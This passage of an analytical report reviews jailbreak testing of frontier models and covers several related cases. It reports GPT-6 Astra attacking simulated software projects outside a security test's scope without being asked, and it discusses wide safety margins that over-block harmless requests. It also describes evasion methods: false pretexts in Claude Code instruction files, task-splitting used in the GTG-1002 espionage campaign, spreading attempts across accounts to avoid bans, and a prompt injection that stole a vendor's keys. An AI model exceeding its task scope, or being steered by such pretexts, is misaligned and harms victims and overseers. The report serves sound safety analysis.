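| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison favours Astra. OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. Their scores do not indicate how often they would help real users who ask for something harmful. OpenAI had also trained Astra against attacks from some of the same programs, though it partly corrects for this by taking half of the prompts from a program that it kept out of Astra's training. Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals for cybersecurity are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol.

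These tests cover the model without its classifiers or monitors. If each such prompt had the average chance of success, an attacker trying one after another would first succeed after about 12 attempts with Astra and two or three with Sol. Twelve attempts would hardly delay a determined user, but they matter more in a finished product, where each failure can also trigger a monitor or count towards a ban.

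OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts, so a larger *n* makes the test harder. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were quite unlike those in its training. This is stronger evidence than the fixed prompts provide, because a real attacker would also adapt.

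With the safeguards on, previously known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of them no longer produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into usable attacks. OpenAI also searched for new methods, found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and changed the safeguards in response. One part of this search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under attack, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

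Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get help that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model still able to do the relevant work, which for cybersecurity was tested on ExploitBench. The testers could see which stages of the system had blocked them, but OpenAI doesn't mention giving them the reasoner's chain of thought, as it had for GPT-5.6. Because the criteria and access differed from those for GPT-5.6, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Astra itself.

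SecureBio, an outside group that specialises in biological risk, tested whether the protected system refused harmful biology requests while answering harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it answered about half the share of harmful requests that Sol did. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Answers to the harmful requests vary in how much they reveal, so an answer is not necessarily dangerous.

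OpenAI can also make Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky and let its monitors look at more of those accounts' activity across conversations. This could hinder someone who splits a task into harmless-looking parts, if they use only one account.

Jailbreak resistance does not always improve from one version to the next. OpenAI noticed regressions in the later models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted the point at which the models refuse high-risk requests, according to thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes OpenAI's system card. A test result for GPT-6 Astra may therefore not apply to the model that replaces it.

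### Capability tests that look like safeguard tests

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated software projects outside the scope of a security test. Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI ran these tests with the cyber classifiers off, and nobody had asked the model for the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The results therefore show what the model does on its own initiative, not how hard it is to jailbreak.

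AISI later tested both Astra models on its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also tested versions without the protections against cyberattacks that the public versions have, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

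These tests indicate how much an attacker could gain from a jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact. A median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would still have to deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, and any security staff defending the network.

### Outside tests of Claude and Gemini

AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks, some using coded text or automated search, and Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards in response, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In February 2026, an automated attack by AISI got past Anthropic's classifiers again. The testing of the later Claude Fable 5 is connected to Anthropic's decision to withdraw that model.

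Much less is public about Google's models. AISI expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, but it lists no post devoted to the safeguards on a Gemini model. Gray Swan's low hijacking rate for Gemini 4 Argon measures resistance to prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Gemini models may be among the unnamed systems in AISI's trends report, in which case AISI has jailbroken them too, but its published work doesn't show whether Gemini resists jailbreaks better than Claude or GPT.

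### What grey-box access proves

When testers with inside information find a universal jailbreak, they reveal an exploitable weakness that was already in the system. An outsider might find the same attack by guessing, by making many more attempts or with the help of an employee who leaks the design. Security engineers in other fields usually try to build systems that remain safe when an attacker knows how they work, and AISI's results show that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 did not meet that standard.

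Grey-box access also helps testers find flaws efficiently. An ordinary attacker whose request fails may not know whether the model refused it, a classifier blocked it or the reasoner flagged it as harmful. A tester who can read the reasoner's chain of thought can see why the attempt failed and change only the part that caused the problem. OpenAI gets more reports for its money and can repair the specific layer at fault.

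For the same reason, "within hours" is probably too short an estimate for a criminal. Nobody has published how long one team takes to break the same commercial system with and without inside information. In the academic attack on the MELON defence, inside knowledge helped but was not essential. But MELON is far simpler than OpenAI's system, so inside knowledge could make a much larger difference for GPT-5.6.

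Immunity from bans may distort the result more than the extra information does. If a jailbreak took 1,000 blocked attempts to develop and the provider closed each account after 25, an outsider would need 40 accounts, which the provider might connect through payment details or similar prompts. A tester who couldn't be banned would need only one. OpenAI confirmed that it had switched off bans for AISI's tests in 2025, but didn't say in its description of the GPT-5.6 tests whether it had done so again.

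Bans give less protection once a jailbreak is finished. A good jailbreak triggers few warnings, so someone who buys or copies it avoids most of its inventor's risk of being banned. The provider would then have to notice the misuse in a later review of the logs. Grey-box tests therefore exaggerate the danger more for attackers who start from scratch than for those who already have a working jailbreak.

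Government tests can also make a system look safer than it is. AISI divides its time among many models and reports what it finds, while a state group could concentrate on one product and keep its findings secret.

### Who decides what the public learns

Most of what the public knows about AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 comes from one paragraph in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that AISI succeeded in every round, and the admission is more believable because it was against OpenAI's interest. But the paragraph leaves out how many rounds there were, how long each jailbreak took, and how many of the repairs AISI could check. OpenAI has a fuller internal report on its safeguards but withholds parts of it because they could help attackers.

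AISI has reason to be cautious about what it publishes, since it depends on voluntary access that a developer who disliked its publications could presumably withdraw. It doesn't name the models in its trends report, which it says is not meant to compare particular models or developers. Withholding the names protects companies whose products took 10 minutes to break and may make them more willing to cooperate, but it also removes a commercial reason to improve, since customers can't avoid the weakest products.

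AISI publishes unwelcome findings under its own name, such as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and the attacks Astra made without being asked. But none of the red-team posts it had listed by 23 November 2026 is devoted to jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The jailbreak section of the Astra system card describes tests by OpenAI, SecureBio and the four private organisations, but none by AISI. AISI may not have tested Astra's safeguards before the launch, or it may have tested them without either side publishing the result. The best available evidence on whether outsiders can jailbreak Astra therefore comes from testers OpenAI selected, using criteria OpenAI set.

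## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Once a model is on sale, anyone can look for weaknesses in it, not just the testers its developer chose before release. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past some safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the US government restricted the model three days after its release. The main events are well documented, but the people involved disagree about how serious the finding was.

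### From release to suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had access to the same ability.

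According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reports that an external bug bounty accounted for more than 1,000 of those hours. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. Anthropic warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

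The first public claim of a bypass came a day after the release. A jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced on 10 June that his team had got past Fable 5's safety classifier, according to Arms Cyber, a security company. Anthropic disputed this, and a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that his post only showed the model continuing to respond after it had refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

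That is a narrow definition. Trained refusal is a safeguard too, and most researchers would call overcoming it to get prohibited help a jailbreak. But Anthropic's reply is reasonable if the question is whether the public was in danger. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the opposite view, that the restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The post is a few lines long and gives no details of what the model did.

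Amazon's finding had far greater consequences. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had used a series of prompts to obtain restricted information about cyberattacks, according to a Politico report summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether Amazon had already begun its own testing. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, so a ban would presumably cost it money.

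The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an export control that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

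Accounts of the hours before the order conflict. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes' notice and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless national security never came up in the earlier talks. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of having used the same method, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this suspicion with the company and that it blocks access from inside China.

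On 26 June, the government allowed a set of approved American organisations to resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on how it had set the classifiers. It deliberately has them block some requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

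A margin can limit what a jailbreak obtains, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and seriously harmful requests score at least 80. One developer blocks requests that score 60 or more, and a stricter developer blocks those that score 30 or more. An attacker then finds a disguise that lowers any score by 35 points. The disguise lowers a request for a working exploit from 80 to 45, which gets it past the first developer's classifier but not the stricter one's. It lowers a routine code check from 50 to 15, which gets past both, but the first developer would have allowed that request without the disguise.

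A wider safety margin produces more harmless bypasses because it blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic calls these bypasses minor jailbreaks. They unblock requests within the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous work, but not the behaviour that the classifiers exist to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually considers its severity low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. Universal jailbreaks concern Anthropic most. It judged all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

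Real disguises lower some scores more than others, and one that made a dangerous request look entirely ordinary would get past even a very wide margin. The distinction between minor and harmful also depends on where Anthropic decides that harm begins, which is difficult in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic therefore tries to stop Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, which requires knowing what all those models can do.

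### What the Amazon researchers obtained

According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which was Anthropic's smallest model when it was released.

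Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and helped to establish bug bounties, went further and said that no jailbreak had occurred. She told reporters that she was the only outside expert to have read the researchers' report, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*. The code contained flaws that were already publicly known. Fable 5 declined one form of the request but accepted another that amounted to much the same defensive work, then wrote test scripts after a few more steps. Security staff find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day.

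Moussouris calls the result of the final step test scripts, while Anthropic calls it a demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. The list of blocked uses that Anthropic published in July includes exploit development under "high-risk dual use", so the researchers seem to have obtained a type of output that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. An attacker would gain almost nothing from it, however, since a much smaller model could write the same code.

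The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the output in Amazon's report, and other researchers who had the report could repeat it. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the flaws were simple and already known. Finding them does not show whether the technique would have led Fable 5 to unknown flaws that only the strongest models can find. Testing this would require applying the technique to much harder code and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but describes no such test. Amazon's report was not public, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic, Moussouris and unnamed officials.

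### The new classifier and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic does not say how many attempts this figure is based on or how much their wording varied. Like the academic tests on old attacks, the figure is weak evidence about modified versions. Even with the original technique, someone with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt would get through after about 100 attempts on average. By then, Anthropic's monitors would have had about 99 failed attempts to notice, and Anthropic says the rare answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

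When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, blocking the exact requests in Amazon's report achieves very little, because Opus 4.8 can do the same work unless its own safeguards stop it. The classifier can improve security much only if the technique would also have worked on harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic played down.

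Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so its agreement would be significant evidence in favour of the original safeguards, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributes only the general judgement to CAISI.

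The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published how many more, but because nearly all requests are harmless, even a small rise affects many customers. Users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Bansal reports that the launch version passed fewer than 5% of requests or sessions to the weaker model. If the true figure were only 1%, it would still be 20 times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although that system covered a much narrower range of subjects. Resilient Cyber reports that asking Fable 5 for recent literature, as research for an article on jailbreaks, set off the classifier.

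Anthropic set an even wider margin for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought the model could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's training rules, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained it. This reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through health and educational questions. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug development.

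Anthropic says the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figures for what it misses. If the claim is right, much of the original margin compensated for the old classifier's inability to distinguish a patient's question from a weapon maker's. Better training data could then replace part of such a margin, though a company may not want to take the time for this before a launch.

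### Why the verdicts differ

Officials had reason to be cautious. Fable 5 was three days old and shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, and nobody yet knew how far the bypass extended. If it had given attackers the full abilities of Mythos 5, each day of delay would have given them more time to use those abilities, whereas a mistaken suspension could be reversed. Acting quickly would have been even more important if the suspicion about a Chinese group had any basis.

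An export control was a strange remedy, though. By its terms, it would have left Fable 5 available to criminals who were American citizens, and it stopped them only because Anthropic could not separate Americans from everyone else. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the national security concern. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier for one technique, which suggests that officials either had come to see the problem as limited or were satisfied by Anthropic's other promises. Those included giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and advance copies of Anthropic's reports on misuse.

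Anthropic had an obvious interest in the jailbreak being judged minor, since the withdrawal kept it from selling its newest model to the public for more than two weeks. It also chose and ran the comparison with weaker models. On 12 June it warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. That may be true, but it doesn't show that this jailbreak was harmless. Anthropic's case is more persuasive where it has outside support, such as Moussouris's reading of the report.

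More than a hundred security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the restrictions, and many also objected to the classifiers. They saw the behaviour that alarmed officials as useful work that Fable 5 should have done when first asked. Defenders opposed the ban because they needed this work, though some of it could also help attackers. Moussouris argued that the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could turn to open-weight and Chinese models that the controls did not cover. She has held similar views for years. Between 2013 and 2017 she helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of dual-use technology, and secured exemptions for defensive research.

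On the public evidence, Anthropic and Moussouris are probably right that the Amazon researchers obtained little of value to an attacker. It is unclear whether the technique could have produced more. It is also impossible to tell from this one case whether the suspension prevented any attacks, because no misuse of Fable 5 from its first three days has been confirmed and there is no way to observe what would have happened without the order. The people known to have bypassed its safeguards were a publicity-seeking jailbreaker and researchers at a large company, so the episode provides almost no evidence about criminals. It does show that testers can spend thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak and a bypass that a government considers intolerable can still emerge within days, because the testers and the government were looking for different things.

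### Tests of Fable 5 since June

Franco (2026), who heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated attacks. He combined 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories with four families of jailbreak technique to make hundreds of thousands of attempts. He counted an apparent success only if a panel of three AI models confirmed it. He concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

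This conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a collection of narrow ones could produce the same result. Broad tests of harm also usually include subjects, such as harassment or fraud, that Fable 5's strictest classifiers do not cover. Automated grading may have exaggerated the harm, although a panel of three judges should make fewer errors than one.

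*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's search in July also found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In late 2026 Gray Swan's tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica, which does not say how large the effect was for Anthropic's models. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. Neither Franco's tests nor FAR.AI's search covered Fable 5.1 or 5.2.

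When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks and formed a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A better channel might have let Anthropic examine the Amazon finding before cabinet members became involved, but it would not have settled how serious the finding was, because developers and governments had no agreed measure of severity.

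### Anthropic's severity scale

Companies had struggled with related questions before the Fable 5 dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) acknowledged that it can be hard to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capability and to evaluate models against them. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

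The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak receives points on four axes.

**Capability gain** has a top score of 4, for output that is expert-level or greatly speeds up an expert's work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score falls if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

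**Breadth** is the number of distinct targets or types of attack a method works for. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a jailbreak into a working attack. Raters assume the attacker already has the jailbreak. A jailbreak that takes many attempts and careful prompting can therefore score low on this axis even if it is extremely useful to experienced hackers.

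**Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A published jailbreak gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which raters may not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with another makes it more dangerous. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale, where a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4 and a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials would be CJS-0.

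Because grading stops when the capability gain is zero, Amazon's finding would presumably be rated CJS-0, based on Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic thus helped write a scale that would give its lowest rating to the jailbreak that had cost it more than two weeks of sales. The rule is still reasonable, since jailbreaks that give attackers something new are the most worrying. But it makes the choice of test material very important, because a researcher who demonstrates a powerful technique on an easy target could receive a zero unless a rater also tries it on a harder one.

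### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks and closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The framework measures severity by capability gain and capability scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It scores each of these four components from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware describes the lowest and highest scores for each component.

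| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated categories of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a knowledgeable person to steer it | A novice can use it, with little effort, to automate an attack |
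| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain counts for more than the other three because it limits how high or low the final rating can go. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that gets a zero may still be harmful, and the company should deal with it through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

Both scales use a moving baseline, so the same jailbreak can receive different ratings at different times. The table applies the Forum's components to Anthropic's Log4Shell example, first just before the flaw became public and then in 2026. The scores are invented, except for the 2026 capability gain, which must be zero. The example assumes that somebody posted the jailbreak online between the two dates.

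| Component | Early December 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capability gain | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 7 | 6 |

The two sums are almost equal because the jailbreak has become easier to find as its value to an attacker has disappeared, so a scale that only added up points would rate the two cases about the same. The zero for capability gain limits the 2026 rating under the Forum's rule, and under Anthropic's draft the jailbreak would be CJS-0 regardless of its other three scores.

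The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, inspired both scales, but its base score describes the flaw itself. HHS, the US health department, listed the Log4Shell flaw at 10, and that score did not fall when scanners became able to detect it. A fixed score is easier to look up and compare but would be misleading for jailbreaks, because an answer that only one model could give in January may be available from a dozen by December.

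One disadvantage of a moving baseline is that when a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe, even though attackers as a whole are better equipped than before. A company can still use the scales to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but they don't show a government whether the total danger is growing.

### Objections and alternatives

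Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but argues that companies should not control a scale that rates their own products. It would prefer that an independent body control it, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project, so he also has an interest in the outcome. The founding members also include a representative from Anthropic.

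He also objects that the criteria leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak that makes a customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing might make an agent with access to a company's servers destroy its data. Software security had a similar problem. For years the US government set deadlines for fixing flaws largely by their CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that policy with one that takes such circumstances into account.

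An older formula gives very different results because it does not measure capability gain at all. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30Q),

where V is the share of tested vendors whose models are vulnerable, M the share of tested models, S the share of prohibited subjects to which the method can be adapted, and Q the average quality of the output. A jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with output quality of 80%, scores 6.95. One that defeated only Fable 5 in the same sample could score at most 6.65, even if it worked on every subject and released the full abilities of Mythos 5. A method that drew perfectly accurate but widely known information from all ten models could score 10.

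0DIN's formula is suited to judging how widespread a weakness is across the industry. It would have been of little use to officials deciding whether to suspend one unusually capable model. The Forum's framework fits that decision better, but it is still a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings until then.

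## Company reports on criminals and state groups

Contests and government tests show how well skilled people can attack a model when they have permission. The companies that run the models also have records of what criminals and spies type into them, and some publish reports on the users they ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers about 40 operations the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026.

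### How a developer finds and identifies an offender

Some investigations begin with an automatic alert. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to American models. Other investigations begin with a tip. A group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted Anthropic to an operator in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to a political propagandist in Kenya.

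Patterns of activity can also expose an operation. Anthropic detected signs of coordination among a set of news websites that published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. About 70 of these sites, all fake, shared infrastructure, which let investigators trace them to one account and then to a French advertising agency.

Investigators find it harder to identify who is behind an account than to find the account. Operators sometimes identify themselves. The people running three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Anthropic checked these statements against public sources. It states how confident it is in many of its conclusions. For example, it concluded with low confidence that a man recruiting informants among Uyghurs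 in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

The skill shown in an attack used to be another clue to who was behind it, because only well-funded groups could run large, complex operations. Anthropic thinks skill is no longer a useful clue, because a model can now supply much of it. The company identified two members of one Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job at a security company.

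Anthropic publishes the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse. It often lists the websites and internet addresses an operation used so that other companies can block them. In its biological cases, it withholds some technical details and the names of institutions and countries, partly because the people involved are working scientists who may have meant no harm.

### The data-extortion operation of 2025

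Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-2002 (GTG is short for "Generative Threat Group"). It may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

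The criminal used Claude Code at nearly every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal move through victims' networks, and disguised malicious software so that antivirus programs would miss it. It also sorted the stolen records, used victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually within two or three days, though Anthropic writes elsewhere in the report that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anybody paid.

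The criminal misrepresented the purpose of the work in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read each time. The criminal therefore evaded the safeguards mainly with a false pretext. One of Anthropic's sample documents also mentions bypassed safety measures, without explaining how they were bypassed. Anthropic labels these samples "simulated", so readers cannot use them to check what the model wrote.

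After the criminal had stolen the victims' data, Anthropic banned the accounts, gave technical details to partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

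The operators built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also lied to the model about who they were and why they wanted the work done. The attacks combined a false pretext with the task-splitting that Glukhov and colleagues described in theory. The length of the attack eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

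Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples, depending on where in each range the actual times fell. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10% to 20% of the "total effort" overall, but it does not define effort. Because choosing a target takes little time but matters a great deal, these percentages are a better measure of the labour saved than of who was in charge.

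The model also produced false results, such as passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it produced, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic names no victims and lists none of the internet addresses, domain names or file signatures that security companies normally share after an attack so that others can search their own records for signs of the same group. It also gives no evidence for its conclusion that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic may have had good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting victims or a government investigation. Its 2026 report does include such technical details for many cases.

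Anthropic has also given very different impressions of how independently its model acted. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case. Three months after the extortion report, while presenting GTG-1002 as an escalation, Anthropic wrote that people in the earlier operations had remained "very much in the loop". Both statements can be true if a person directed the model and the model carried out every step.

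### Fraud and extortion in 2026

Anthropic's largest criminal case of 2026 concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to release it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. He also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Other affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to make the company pay.

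One of the extortionists also claimed that two of the companies he had broken into paid him bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000, which would mean he made money both lawfully and unlawfully from the same victims.

A Russian-speaking criminal tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data, through extortion or sale. He then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. He didn't reach it, but he stole a vendor's access keys by planting instructions that the vendor's automated test system followed. This was prompt injection against the vendor, so it doesn't show that he could jailbreak Claude.

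Anthropic doesn't describe Claude refusing any of these criminals. It is unclear whether the model never objected or Anthropic left the objections out.

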